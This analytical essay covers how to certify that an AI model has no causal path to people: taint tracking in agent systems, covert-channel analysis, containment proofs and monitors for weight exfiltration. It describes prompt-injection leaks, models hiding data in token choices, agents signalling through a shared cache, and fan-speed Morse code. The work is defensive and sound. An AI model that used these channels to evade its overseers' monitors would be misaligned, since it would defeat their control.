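Most trackers for AI agents defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an agent obeys them. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, both use the dual-LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while another reads that data but can only return values. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the purpose as keeping the planner's context free of taint.

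In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. FIDES lets its planner work step by step but replaces marked data with variable names. If a user asks it to post three emails to a chat channel, the planner issues a command to post "the contents of variable 1", and FIDES then inserts the emails. The planner never read the untrusted emails, so its decision to post them still counts as trusted. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo.

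Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which guarantees that secret data can't change the public results of any given sequence of steps the agent takes. It doesn't stop secret data from affecting which sequence the agent takes. Noninterference covers both, but they found it "too restrictive" because it would in effect ban any tool call with publicly visible results once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets.

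That is a sensible compromise for preventing document theft, but it would not protect the technician. Sending the alert and not sending it are different sequences of steps, so a property of this kind can hold in the warehouse even though the model decides whether the technician gets a call.

### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues aimed for the stronger property. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a language model carries a label. They wrote its interpreter in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker, so their theorems describe the same software that calls the language model.

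Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for systems that behave randomly, as language models do. Suppose two runs start from states that differ only in data labeled as off-limits to an observer. If the program always finishes, the theorem guarantees that each result the observer might get is equally likely in both runs. McLean's terminal passed the weaker test for nondeterministic machines by sometimes printing a random string. It would fail this one, because the true secret appears more often than it would by chance.

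The theorem is "termination-insensitive", which means that hidden data may still affect whether the program finishes. The two sets of probabilities only have to be compatible, meaning that some single set, adding up to no more than 1, is at least as large as both for every result. The two sets could then be made equal by letting some of the unfinished runs finish. The gap between them can't exceed the average of the two chances of not finishing. If a program always finishes when the hidden setting is "normal" and fails to finish one time in ten when it is "high", the gap is at most 5%.

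The proof compares the real interpreter with an imaginary one that skips a computation and returns an empty value as soon as the computation's label becomes invisible to the observer. The imaginary interpreter never uses hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both starting states. It also produces every visible result at least as often as the real one. Its probabilities are therefore the single set the theorem requires.

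The theorem allows hidden data to stop the program, and warehouse staff notice when software stalls. The 5% bound doesn't cover this because it applies only to the results of finished runs. To use the theorem to support "no causal path", an operator would also have to show that the program always finishes, or that nobody can tell when it doesn't.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL. The skipped-branch trick works on its interpreter. Its retry loop also leaks, because it is ordinary Python that runs outside the interpreter and tracks no labels. When a policy blocks an attempt, the loop tries again, so an attacker's code can test a different bit of a secret each time. Whether the policy blocks the attempt reveals that bit, and the code can repeat this until it has the whole secret. LLMbda runs its retry loop inside the tracked language, where the agent rehearses in a simulated environment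 before it acts in the real one.

Garby and colleagues object that auditors can't easily check the exceptions in FIDES. It ignores secrets that leak through the choice of steps, and it can let small values such as a yes-or-no answer past a policy, though they acknowledge that Microsoft's own evaluation left this second exception switched off. On a given run, an auditor can't tell whether a value passed as a harmless exception or as a leak. LLMbda requires each exception to appear explicitly in the program, and another theorem shows that exceptions for untrusted data can't expose secrets.

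On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, which covered sixteen tasks, nine attacks and three language models, with three repetitions of each combination. In about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed tools that the agent's plan would never use, so separating planning from reading was generally enough to defeat it. The other third gave 423 runs that tested the labels more directly, and both failures were among them. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's plan contained an exception that let it trust the file, and the same attack failed when exceptions were disabled.

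Without an attack, the LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 with its policy checks on and 32 with them off. So strict tracking need not halve an agent's usefulness, although part of the LLMbda agent's score comes from exceptions like the one that let the attack through.

### NeuroTaint

The other systems check labels while an agent runs. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reads the agent's log afterwards and tries to reconstruct which sources influenced which actions. NeuroTaint uses separate methods for paraphrase, influence on decisions, and memory.

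To find copied or reworded text, it first plants a random string in the source and searches for that string in later tool calls. If the string is missing, it looks for shared sequences of characters. It then compares meanings, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and repeats the comparison with short passages of the source. In one test, a web page told an agent to put a patient's details into a report but reword them. The comparison of meanings linked the report to the page, although none of the original phrases remained.

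If the text shows no link, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same tool call. This resembles the noninterference equation, but it covers only one history and relies on a language model's judgment instead of a second run.

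NeuroTaint saves labels alongside the data an agent stores in memory and restores them when the agent retrieves that data. It could therefore link a report to a confidential forecast that the agent had stored in a session three days earlier.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. Data from the source influenced the final action in half of the scenarios.

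| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences missed, out of 200 | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score (combines both kinds of error; 1 is perfect) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The benchmark was designed around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for, whereas FIDES is meant to block dangerous calls, not explain them, so the comparison favors NeuroTaint. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved meaning that had faded through repeated paraphrase or storage, and the other three involved influence on a decision. NeuroTaint still found 187 of 200 influences, which would make it very useful to an investigator, but a certifier could not rely on it to sign a statement that there were none.

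### When the agent itself is the marked source

All four systems were built to keep untrusted input from steering an agent, so their labels start on web pages, emails and files. Costa and colleagues explicitly trust the language model and its configuration. If a model receives only trusted text, its response counts as trusted too. To track the model's own influence, an operator would have to label every response as the model produces it.

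Many of these mechanisms then stop helping. FIDES hides emails from the planner so that the plan stays unmarked, but if the planner is the source, the plan and everything the agent does carry the mark from the start. An LLMbda program can clear a conversation, which also removes its label. That makes sense when the danger came from something in the conversation, but if the danger is the model, the operator has to restore the label after every clearing.

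The list of sinks also changes. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check policies only before tool calls. But a reply to a user is the most obvious violation of a claim that a system is isolated from people.

Marking everything the model outputs is no longer over-marking, since all of it does come from the model. The difficult tracking begins after the output leaves the agent. In the warehouse this is an advantage, because the controller and the maintenance program are ordinary software that engineers can analyse branch by branch. A tracker for those two programs would not have to work out what a language model did with its input.

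A model under suspicion also has more ways to evade detection than a hidden instruction on a web page does. Cai and colleagues exclude concealed messages, such as text spelled with lookalike characters, from the attacks they consider. NeuroTaint's comparisons work only if the wording or meaning stays recognisable, and a capable model could choose an encoding that preserves neither. Conservative labels don't have this weakness, because they depend only on where the data came from.

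### Whether a label survives outside the tracker

Suppose the warehouse adds a second language model that turns the cooling log into a weekly summary for the manager. The conservative rule gives the summary every label in the log. These labels survive rewording, but they will sometimes be wrong because the output doesn't always depend on every input. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prompts from more than 2,000 families of open-source projects and found that 12 to 14% of the inserted inputs had no visible effect on the output.

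Their tool removes such unnecessary labels by measuring attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier parts of its text. They prove that, for small changes, an input can affect the output only if some later position attends to it. But they also prove that an input that gets very little attention can still affect the output. In their example, an input gets an attention weight of about two billionths, yet giving it a different value would reverse the output. Xu and colleagues compare this to the branch not taken, because the input's own value determines how much attention it gets.

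Sightline therefore relies on a statistical guarantee. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44 to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test on an agent under attack, with a looser limit of 5%, it removed half. The guarantee holds on average across many programs, provided that new programs resemble those used for calibration. Xu and colleagues note that influences within one prompt template tend to be missed together. The manager's summary uses the same template every week, so if Sightline missed the cooling model's influence once, it might well miss it every week. An operator who wants to certify that there is no causal path should keep the conservative label and accept that it is sometimes unnecessary.

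Ordinary programs don't track labels, so their output loses them. The contractor's maintenance program, for example, reads the log as plain text and would ignore any label stored beside an entry. FIDES handles such tools without inspecting their code. Someone declares which data a tool may read and write, and FIDES labels everything the tool writes with the labels of its inputs and of everything it may have read. Every alert from the maintenance program would then carry the model's label. This works only if the declaration includes the log. If the operator doesn't know that the program reads the log, the label is lost there, so the operator still needs some of the knowledge that tracking was meant to make unnecessary. LLMbda has a similar limit, since Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are inside the program.

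If the contractor runs the maintenance program on its own computers, the operator also has to trust the contractor to preserve the label. Current practice gives the operator little reason for that trust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what AI agents do and why. They found few reports of records protected against tampering, and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to outcome. A contractor could accidentally remove the label when converting a file, and the operator would have no way to tell.

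The cautious response is to treat any connection to an untracked company as a sink, as if a person there were reading the data. Under that rule, the warehouse fails certification as soon as the log reaches the contractor, even in a month when the maintenance program sends no alerts.

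## The case that no certificate can rule out every channel

An operator can cut off the contractor's access to the log once somebody knows that the contractor reads it, but sceptics doubt that anyone can be sure of having found every such connection. Their first argument is that no procedure can recognise isolation in every program, which is a result from the theory of computation. Their second is that a proof covers only the channels somebody wrote down, and a system may have channels that its description omits.

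### A reduction from the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, somebody could use it to write a program that reads another program's text, then stops if that program would run forever when given its own text, and runs forever if it would stop. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

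The same difficulty applies to noninterference. Any program T, with an input I, can be built into a warehouse's controller so that the controller carries out one more step of T at each tick of a clock. Until T stops, the controller discards the model's settings and the technician's screen shows "all clear". After T stops, the screen shows the next setting the model sends.

If T never stops, the screen shows "all clear" in every history, and deleting the model's actions changes nothing. If T stops after a thousand steps, consider a history in which the clock ticks a thousand times, the model sends "high" and the technician checks the screen. The screen shows "high", but without the model's action it would show "all clear", so the equation fails. The warehouse is therefore noninterfering exactly when T never stops, and a procedure that recognised noninterference in every program would also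 solve the halting problem.

T has to run in the background for this to work. If the controller froze whenever it received a setting and stayed frozen until T finished, the technician would notice the freeze, and the warehouse would fail whether or not T ever stopped.

A tester who tries one history after another will eventually find a breach if there is one, but no such search can confirm that there is none. Any sound method of proof must therefore miss some systems that are isolated. Otherwise, searching for a breach and for a proof side by side would settle every case, which no procedure can do. Suppose T looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying that warehouse would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists.

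### The claim that a superintelligence can't be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a machine that runs a program on an input describing the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Their proof uses a program named HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then does something harmful. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. No procedure can determine whether T stops for every T and I, so no procedure can identify the harmful programs in every case.

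To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but they consider it useless here because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under those restrictions. They conclude that whoever judges whether a machine is harmful can at best make the error rate very small, but never zero.

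*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, argues that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. That suggestion fits current systems poorly, since today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs.

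Containment verification treats the model as an arbitrary source of commands, so only the layer around the model has to be simple, even if the model can simulate every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues don't consider this separation between the model and the layer when they dismiss restricted programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment is also stricter than a certifier needs, because the control strategy must let every harmless program act. Without that requirement, a strategy that blocked everything would qualify. A certifier can refuse any system that wasn't designed to be checked, even a harmless one. The errors that the theorem makes unavoidable can then all be refusals rather than false certificates. Many useful systems will therefore never get a certificate, and Alfonseca and colleagues are probably right about that.

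### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, so they have finitely many states, which makes plain noninterference decidable. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, a 2011 conference paper by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, gives an algorithm that runs two copies of the machine, one with the forbidden party's actions and one without, as in Rushby's proof. It collects every pair of states that the two copies can reach together. A machine with n states has at most n² such pairs, however long it runs. The machine is insecure exactly when the observer would see a difference between the two states in some reachable pair.

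The warehouse needs only three pairs. The second copy's count never leaves 0, because nobody but the model can raise it.

| Count with and without the model's actions | Original warehouse | With a layer that drops the second "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both screens show "all clear" | Both screens show "all clear" |
| 1 and 0 | Both screens show "all clear" | Both screens show "all clear" |
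| 2 and 0 | One screen shows "alert" | The copies never reach this pair |

The running time grows at most with the square of the number of states. An extended version, *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013), makes it nearly proportional to the number of states by automatically constructing Rushby's groups of similar-looking states. The algorithm starts with each state in a separate group. It merges the states before and after each of the model's actions, then merges any states reached from merged states by the same action, and stops if two states in a group show different screens. It finds the original warehouse insecure for the reason already worked out by hand.

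It also returns two histories as evidence. Here, the model sends "high" once in the first and twice in the second. Both histories are empty once the model's actions are deleted, yet the technician sees a different screen after each. A certifier who refuses to certify the warehouse could give the operator this pair as the reason.

A check that is fast relative to the number of states can still take a long time, because that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. A program with 300 on-off variables, which take up about as much memory as 38 characters of text, can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Eggert and colleagues suggest methods that handle large sets of states at once, but they call the performance of these methods "unpredictable in general". A certifier will therefore want either a very small gateway or a short description of a larger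 one, backed by a refinement proof like seL4's.

Some properties remain undecidable even for finite machines. Suppose the operator allows the model's reports to reach the technician, but only through a reviewer. The operator would presumably want to know that the technician learns nothing about the model that the reviewer hadn't seen. A reviewer who passes on a sealed envelope would violate this. In the 2011 paper, Eggert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide one such property, TO-security, for every finite machine, even if the policy has only four parties. The 2013 version proves the same of a closely related property.

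TO-security is hard to check because it compares complete records of what the parties have seen, and those records can grow forever even on a machine with only a few states. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that starts with two numbered lists of words. The puzzle is to decide whether some sequence of numbers picks out words that spell the same text from both lists. No algorithm can do this for every pair of lists. Eggert and colleagues turn each pair into a small machine in which one party spells a text and another names the numbers. The machine violates TO-security exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

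The literal claim of "no causal path" avoids this problem. It allows no influence on people, through a reviewer or anyone else, so plain noninterference can express it. The undecidable properties become relevant when the operator asks for an exception.

### Channels that nobody listed

The argument from computability therefore fails against a certifier who chooses what to certify. The argument from missing channels is much harder to answer because it also applies to small, simple systems.

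The program HaltHarm illustrates this. It harms people only in its last step, because running T beforehand can't affect anyone, "as a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". This is true by definition, since a Turing machine is a mathematical object, but a real computer running T draws power and warms the room.

Every proof of noninterference depends on a similar idealisation, because it covers only the outputs included in the description. For example, the warehouse that ignores the log and sends an alert every thirtieth day has a correct unwinding proof, and the algorithm would classify it as secure. But a technician in that warehouse can hear the compressors and feel the cold, and both depend on the model's setting. The description includes only what the technician sees on a screen. If its author adds sound and temperature to the technician's observations, the proof rightly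 fails.

A theorem about a system's description cannot reveal that the description omits an observation, because the list of observations is one of the theorem's premises. Certifying only simple systems does not avoid the problem. Even a gateway with two states is a physical device in a building, and its description can leave out ways of observing it. The machines that Eggert and colleagues analyse also omit time, so their algorithm could still declare a system secure if the technician's screen responded more slowly whenever the model was busy. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their formal model omits timing, side channels, concurrency and hardware behaviour, and describe this as a standard limitation of all formal verification.

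Lampson thought the number of channels through an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so designers could in principle list and block them all. Lampson doubted that they could do so rigorously, and the 1973 list shows why, since its contents depended on who happened to contribute. It contained the leaks Lampson had thought of, plus two from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Signals sent through file locks and through the load on the machine, both Fraser's, were the subtlest on the list. More recent designers have had the same trouble. According to a passage by Matthew Green that Willison (2026) quotes, AI agents in separately isolated sandboxes found that they could leave each other instructions in a shared package cache.

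This standard need not apply to every certification. Engineers can approve a bridge without listing every load that could cross it because its safety margin can absorb an unforeseen load, but a single unlisted channel makes "no causal path" false. Experience is also a worse guide to hidden channels than to the safety of bridges or phones. Lampson pointed out that a customer can tell from wrong answers that a program works badly, but generally has no sign that it is leaking data. Likewise, if the model's settings lead staff to take slightly shorter breaks, nobody will report it.

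### Physical separation and one-way links

The most promising reply is to build the system so that there are fewer channels to list. Most of Lampson's examples, including the file locks and the machine's load, require both programs to share a computer. Eggert and colleagues note that organisations share machines because separate ones cost more. An operator who pays for a separate machine removes every channel that depends on sharing, including those nobody had thought of.

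Any remaining channel has to cross the wall of the room. Physics limits these channels to a fairly short list: heat, sound, vibration, light, radio waves, objects that people carry out, and whatever travels through the cables. Someone would still have to measure how much gets through. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a confined system could send Morse code by varying the speed of its cooling fan. According to the post, if the software is secure and the box blocks such signals, the remaining risk of manipulation comes mostly from the channels that researchers choose to open.

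The cables are the easiest part to control. A one-way link, also called a data diode, can consist of an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. Nothing can travel back, because the receiving end has no light source. An inspector can check this by examining the hardware, without analysing any software.

Suppose the warehouse uses such a link to bring thermometer readings to the model. Over an ordinary network connection, the model's computer would acknowledge the messages it received, and it could signal by delaying or withholding those acknowledgements. The one-way link prevents this by carrying no acknowledgements. The thermometer therefore gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, so it has to send each one several times, and some will still be lost.

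The model also needs to send its setting to the controller. A one-way link prevents anything from coming back, so the model can't use that cable to learn how people respond to its choices. But the setting can still influence the technician through the log. One-way links can therefore establish that the setting is the only thing leaving by cable, and the operator must deal with the setting's influence by other means.

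The remaining assumptions are largely about people. Installers might fit a link backwards or leave a modem in the cabinet for remote support. Either mistake would make the description of the system wrong, along with any certificate based on it. Operators also watch the equipment and restart it when it stalls, so if the model's behaviour can cause a stall, it can affect what an operator does.

Maintenance staff are the hardest to exclude, because the isolated computer needs repairs. The model's activity affects how hard the computer works, and heavy computing wears out fans and power supplies. When a technician comes to replace a worn fan, it is partly because of what the model did, even if every cable is one-way. A failed disk is worse, because the technician carries it out of the room with the model's data on it.

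Lampson's masking can help with some of this. The operator can run the computer at a constant load, replace its parts on fixed dates and destroy the old disks unread. But a part may fail between those dates, and somebody then has to decide whether to go in. To keep the certificate true, the operator would have to leave the computer broken until the next scheduled visit and let a thermostat control the cooling in the meantime.

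## The case for certifying a limit instead of an absence

Many engineers would rather tolerate a small channel than leave a computer broken until the next scheduled visit for the sake of a certificate. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argue in *Covert Channels* that practical high-security systems can never be entirely free of covert channels, partly because reliable communication depends on acknowledgements, which can carry signals. If some channel will always remain, the operator can look for channels, measure them, close the large ones and certify that the rest carry no more than a stated number of bits per second.

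The US Department of Defense included this procedure, called covert-channel analysis, in the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure computers. Gligor's 1993 guide explains how to do it.

### Finding the channels

Gligor describes several ways to search for channels. One of them, syntactic flow analysis, goes through a program one statement at a time and lists the information flows in each, including implicit ones. For each flow, a tool writes a formula requiring the receiving variable to be classified at least as highly as the source. A theorem prover then tries to prove each formula, and any formula it cannot prove marks a possible channel.

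This method catches every flow in the code it examines, but most of its warnings are false because it ignores security checks that block a flow when the program runs. On SCOMP, a secure system made by Honeywell, the prover failed on 68 formulas, and only 14 of the flows they represented caused covert channels. In a program of about twenty lines, another tool reported 117 illegal flows, and all but one were false.

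Noninterference analysis, which checks the unwinding conditions, avoids these false warnings. In 1993 Gligor thought that doing the analysis by hand might be impractical for a system of significant size, and no automated tools could handle one. Tools such as Nickel have since made the analysis much easier for small kernels.

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, works even with an informal description of a system. The analyst lists operations as rows and shared variables as columns, then writes R where an operation reads a variable and M where it modifies one. For the warehouse, the matrix looks like this:

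| Operation | Setting | Log | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sends a setting | M | | |
| The controller applies and logs the setting | R | M | |
| The maintenance program checks the log | (R) | R | M |
| The technician checks the screen | (R) | (R) | R |

The entries without brackets come from examining each component separately. The analyst then adds the indirect reads, shown in brackets, in a step called transitive closure. The maintenance program reads the log, and the controller writes the log after reading the setting, so the maintenance program indirectly reads the setting. The technician reads the alert, which depends on the log, so the technician indirectly reads both the log and the setting. The "setting" column now has an M for the model and an R for the technician, so there may be a channel between them.

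Next, the analyst sets aside channels that the policy permits, that carry nothing useful, or that run from a party to itself. For each remaining channel, the analyst looks for a sequence of actions that would exploit it. Here, sending "high" twice is enough. Someone certifying a limit on influence over people should keep the permitted and useless channels in the analysis, since an authorised or garbled message can affect a technician.

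The matrix is only as accurate as the system description used to build it. Gligor compared entries based on the reference manuals of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, with those from an automated analysis of its source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one of the three variables examined and a third for another. If the warehouse matrix lacked a row for the maintenance program, it would show no connection between the log and the alert.

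### Measuring a channel

A channel's capacity depends on how many different signals fit into a given time. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) defines it as the limit of log N(T) / T as T grows, where N(T) is the number of permitted signals of duration T. Base-2 logarithms give the capacity in bits per unit of time.

Suppose the warehouse model may send its next setting either one hour or two hours after the last. Someone who reads the times in the log can treat a one-hour gap as a 0 and a two-hour gap as a 1. *Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel* (Moskowitz, 1990) describes a channel of this kind that Jonathan Millen, a computer scientist at MITRE, analysed. In that channel, a computer replies after one tick of the clock, or after two if another user is interfering.

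Every sequence of gaps that lasts t hours ends in either a one-hour gap or a two-hour gap. Removing that last gap leaves a shorter sequence, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

The number of sequences therefore goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, which are the Fibonacci numbers. For large t, N(t) grows in proportion to Xᵗ, and substituting this into the equation gives

X⁻¹ + X⁻² = 1.

The largest solution is about 1.618, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.694. The capacity is therefore 0.694 bits per hour.

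Simpler codes are slower. If the sender starts a new signal every two hours, whichever one it sends, the rate is 0.5 bits per hour. Sending equal numbers of 0s and 1s without the extra waiting takes an average of 1.5 hours per bit, or 0.667 bits per hour. To reach 0.694 bits per hour, the sender has to use the shorter gap about 62% of the time.

Over a day, the channel carries about 17 bits, enough to select one of roughly 100,000 messages agreed in advance. (The exact number of sequences that fill a single day is 75,025. The estimate differs because the capacity formula describes the long run.) Each gap can also end with either a "high" or a "normal" setting. If the reader looks at the settings too, the equation becomes 2X⁻¹ + 2X⁻² = 1 and the capacity rises to 1.45 bits per hour, or about 35 bits a day, so measuring only the timing would miss more than half of the capacity.

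Gligor applies a more general method of Millen's to real channels, where the time a signal takes can depend on the previous signal. In one example, a program either fills the operating system's table of open files or leaves room in it, and a second program detects which by trying to open a file. If the table is already full, the first program doesn't need to fill it again, so repeating that signal is quicker. This channel had a capacity of 47.63 bits per second on an IBM computer of the time.

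In another example, the first program puts a file in a folder or takes it out, and the second tries to delete the folder, which works only if the folder is empty. Gligor gives the capacity as 0.512 bits per second, but the solution printed with the calculation yields 0.744. Both examples assume that no other programs are running. Other programs could reduce a channel's capacity by up to about 75%, but a certifier can't assume they will be running.

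### Thresholds and remedies

Gligor lists three ways to handle a known channel. The operator can eliminate it, reduce its capacity by adding noise or delays, or record its use to deter people from exploiting it. In the warehouse, this could mean cutting off the maintenance program's access to the log, letting it read the log only once a day, or keeping a record of every alert and the settings that caused it.

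Each remedy has drawbacks. The folder channel would disappear if Unix allowed people to delete a folder that still had files in it, but existing programs may rely on that deletion failing. Adding delays also slows legitimate work. Records can show that somebody used a channel, but usually not what they sent, because the sender can encrypt it first.

The Department of Defense therefore had to decide which channels were worth addressing. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, sets out three thresholds. The table compares them with two channels in the warehouse.

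| Channel | Bits per day | Orange Book guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 8,640,000 | Anything faster is "high" |
| 1 bit per second | 86,400 | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings |
| 0.1 bits per second | 8,640 | The system should be able to record the use of anything faster |
| Gaps of one or two hours in the log | 17 | Far below every threshold |
| One possible alert a day | 1 | Far below every threshold |

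The upper threshold was based on the speed of many computer terminals at the time, about 100 bits per second. The Department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak data that fast. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), points out that these terminals were teletype machines, which had almost disappeared by then, and that the thresholds were never requirements. At 1 bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in less than nine minutes.

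Gligor says that no specific policy justifies the two lower figures, and that a suitable limit depends on what the system handles. A system that processes 10,000 satellite images might tolerate a channel of 10,000 bits per second, because an hour of leakage would reveal less than 0.2% of them. A system that generates 64-bit keys, each valid for eight hours, would need a limit of about 0.002 bits per second. At 0.1 bits per second, a key would leak in under 11 minutes and be exposed for most of the time it is valid.

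The current US control on covert channels, SC-31 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), doesn't set a bandwidth limit. It calls for an organisation to identify potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Optional enhancements add testing which channels someone could exploit, reducing their bandwidth to values the organisation chooses, and measuring it in normal operation. NIST leaves SC-31 out of all its baselines, the standard sets of controls for different kinds of system, including the one for high-impact systems. A warehouse operator who adopted SC-31 could choose any limit, so a reader would learn very little from "complies with SC-31" without the number.

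### Limits on what a language model's output can hide

A paragraph of ordinary text can hide far more information than a cooling setting. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who controls the server running a language model and wants to steal its weights, the numbers that define the model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and several tokens are often plausible at the same point. The attacker can choose the one that encodes the next piece of stolen data, and the answer will still read normally.

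The defence is to recompute the output. Models usually choose among plausible tokens with pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. If the operator fixes the seed in advance, a trusted second server can work out which token the first should have chosen. Even without an attack, the servers will sometimes produce different results, because small rounding differences can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. An attacker can hide data among these mismatches, so Rinberg and colleagues derived bounds on how much. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

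A patient attacker might leave too little evidence in any single answer to stand out, so Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine evidence across answers. Their monitor keeps seven running scores, each with a different standard for what counts as a suspicious mismatch. Each score starts at 1, rises after an answer with a suspicious mismatch and falls after an answer without one. The size of each change depends on how often honest answers contain such mismatches. The monitor raises an alarm when the average score reaches 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues prove that the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs, provided that honest traffic stays like the traffic used for calibration.

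Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could alter only near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. Against one model, this attacker hid 0.03 bits per token without causing an alarm. At that rate, a 64-bit key would fit into about 2,100 tokens, or a few pages of text. They conclude that such low rates may sufficiently slow the theft of a whole model but don't protect small secrets.

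Recomputation limits what a tampered server can add to a model's output, but not what the model itself can convey. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme gives no protection if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. If the cooling model chose its settings to send a message, the trusted copy would choose the same settings, and the comparison would show no difference.

An operator can limit the model itself by restricting its outputs and counting them. A model that must send either "high" or "normal" exactly on the hour, every hour, can convey at most 24 bits a day through its settings, however those settings are selected. This bound assumes that the software fixes the times and discards everything else the model produces.

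### Why one bit can be too many

The Orange Book's thresholds are for leaking secrets, where the harm usually grows with the amount leaked. Effects on people don't follow this pattern. A fire alarm conveys only one bit but can empty a building. The maintenance program's alert can get a technician out of bed, though it also conveys at most one bit a day, less than one ten-thousandth of the Orange Book's acceptable rate.

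Shannon did not design his measure to capture this. It counts how many messages the sender could have chosen, and he sets their meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". It can even rank alarms in the wrong order. An alert that goes out on half of all days conveys one bit a day on average, while one that goes out on one day in a hundred conveys only about 0.08 bits, though the technician will probably take the rare one more seriously.

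Capacity is also a long-run average, so it can hide a short burst. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel in which the first bit takes one tick to send, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. Because the time per bit keeps doubling, the capacity is zero, yet the channel delivers four bits without error in the first 15 ticks. They propose adding a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy. A warehouse operator could use it to specify that no more than one bit may reach the technician in any 24 hours.

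As with an encrypted log, a channel that conveys no information can still carry influence. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) proves that noninterference implies zero information flow, as long as one party's inputs are independent of everyone else's. But zero information flow doesn't imply noninterference. Suppose a lamp by the technician's desk switches on or off each time the model sends a command, and also each time a hidden timer fires. If the timer is equally likely to have fired an odd or an even number of times, the lamp is equally likely to be on whatever the model does. The technician can't learn anything about the model from the lamp, so the capacity is zero. Yet every command still switches the lamp, and if the technician inspects the compressors whenever it is on, one more command can decide whether tonight's inspection happens. A measured capacity of zero therefore doesn't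 establish that there is no causal path.

### What a low limit rules out

Those who favour limits can accept all of this and still argue that a small channel is much safer than a large one. In an interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Millen observed that under noninterference, even a fraction of a bit is too much. Millen said that people really want to know whether someone can set up a recurrent channel that yields a large or unlimited amount of information.

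The comparable worry about influence on people is sustained persuasion, which a tight limit prevents. At one bit a day, a year of alerts could spell out only about 45 characters. A model restricted to that channel can't argue with the technician, flatter them or adjust its story to their replies. An operator can obtain this valuable guarantee without proving that the model has no effect on anyone.

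The Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second is far too loose for this purpose. A model could stay within it and still send someone 86,400 bits a day, which is about 1,800 words of plain English even without compression.

A much lower limit can also fail if the recipient already has the longer message. Suppose the alert includes a fault code, and each code refers the technician to a page of instructions in a manual. Choosing among 10,000 codes takes just over 13 bits, and the technician may then spend hours following a procedure the model selected. The limit restricts how many pages the model can choose from, but not how much work each page requires.

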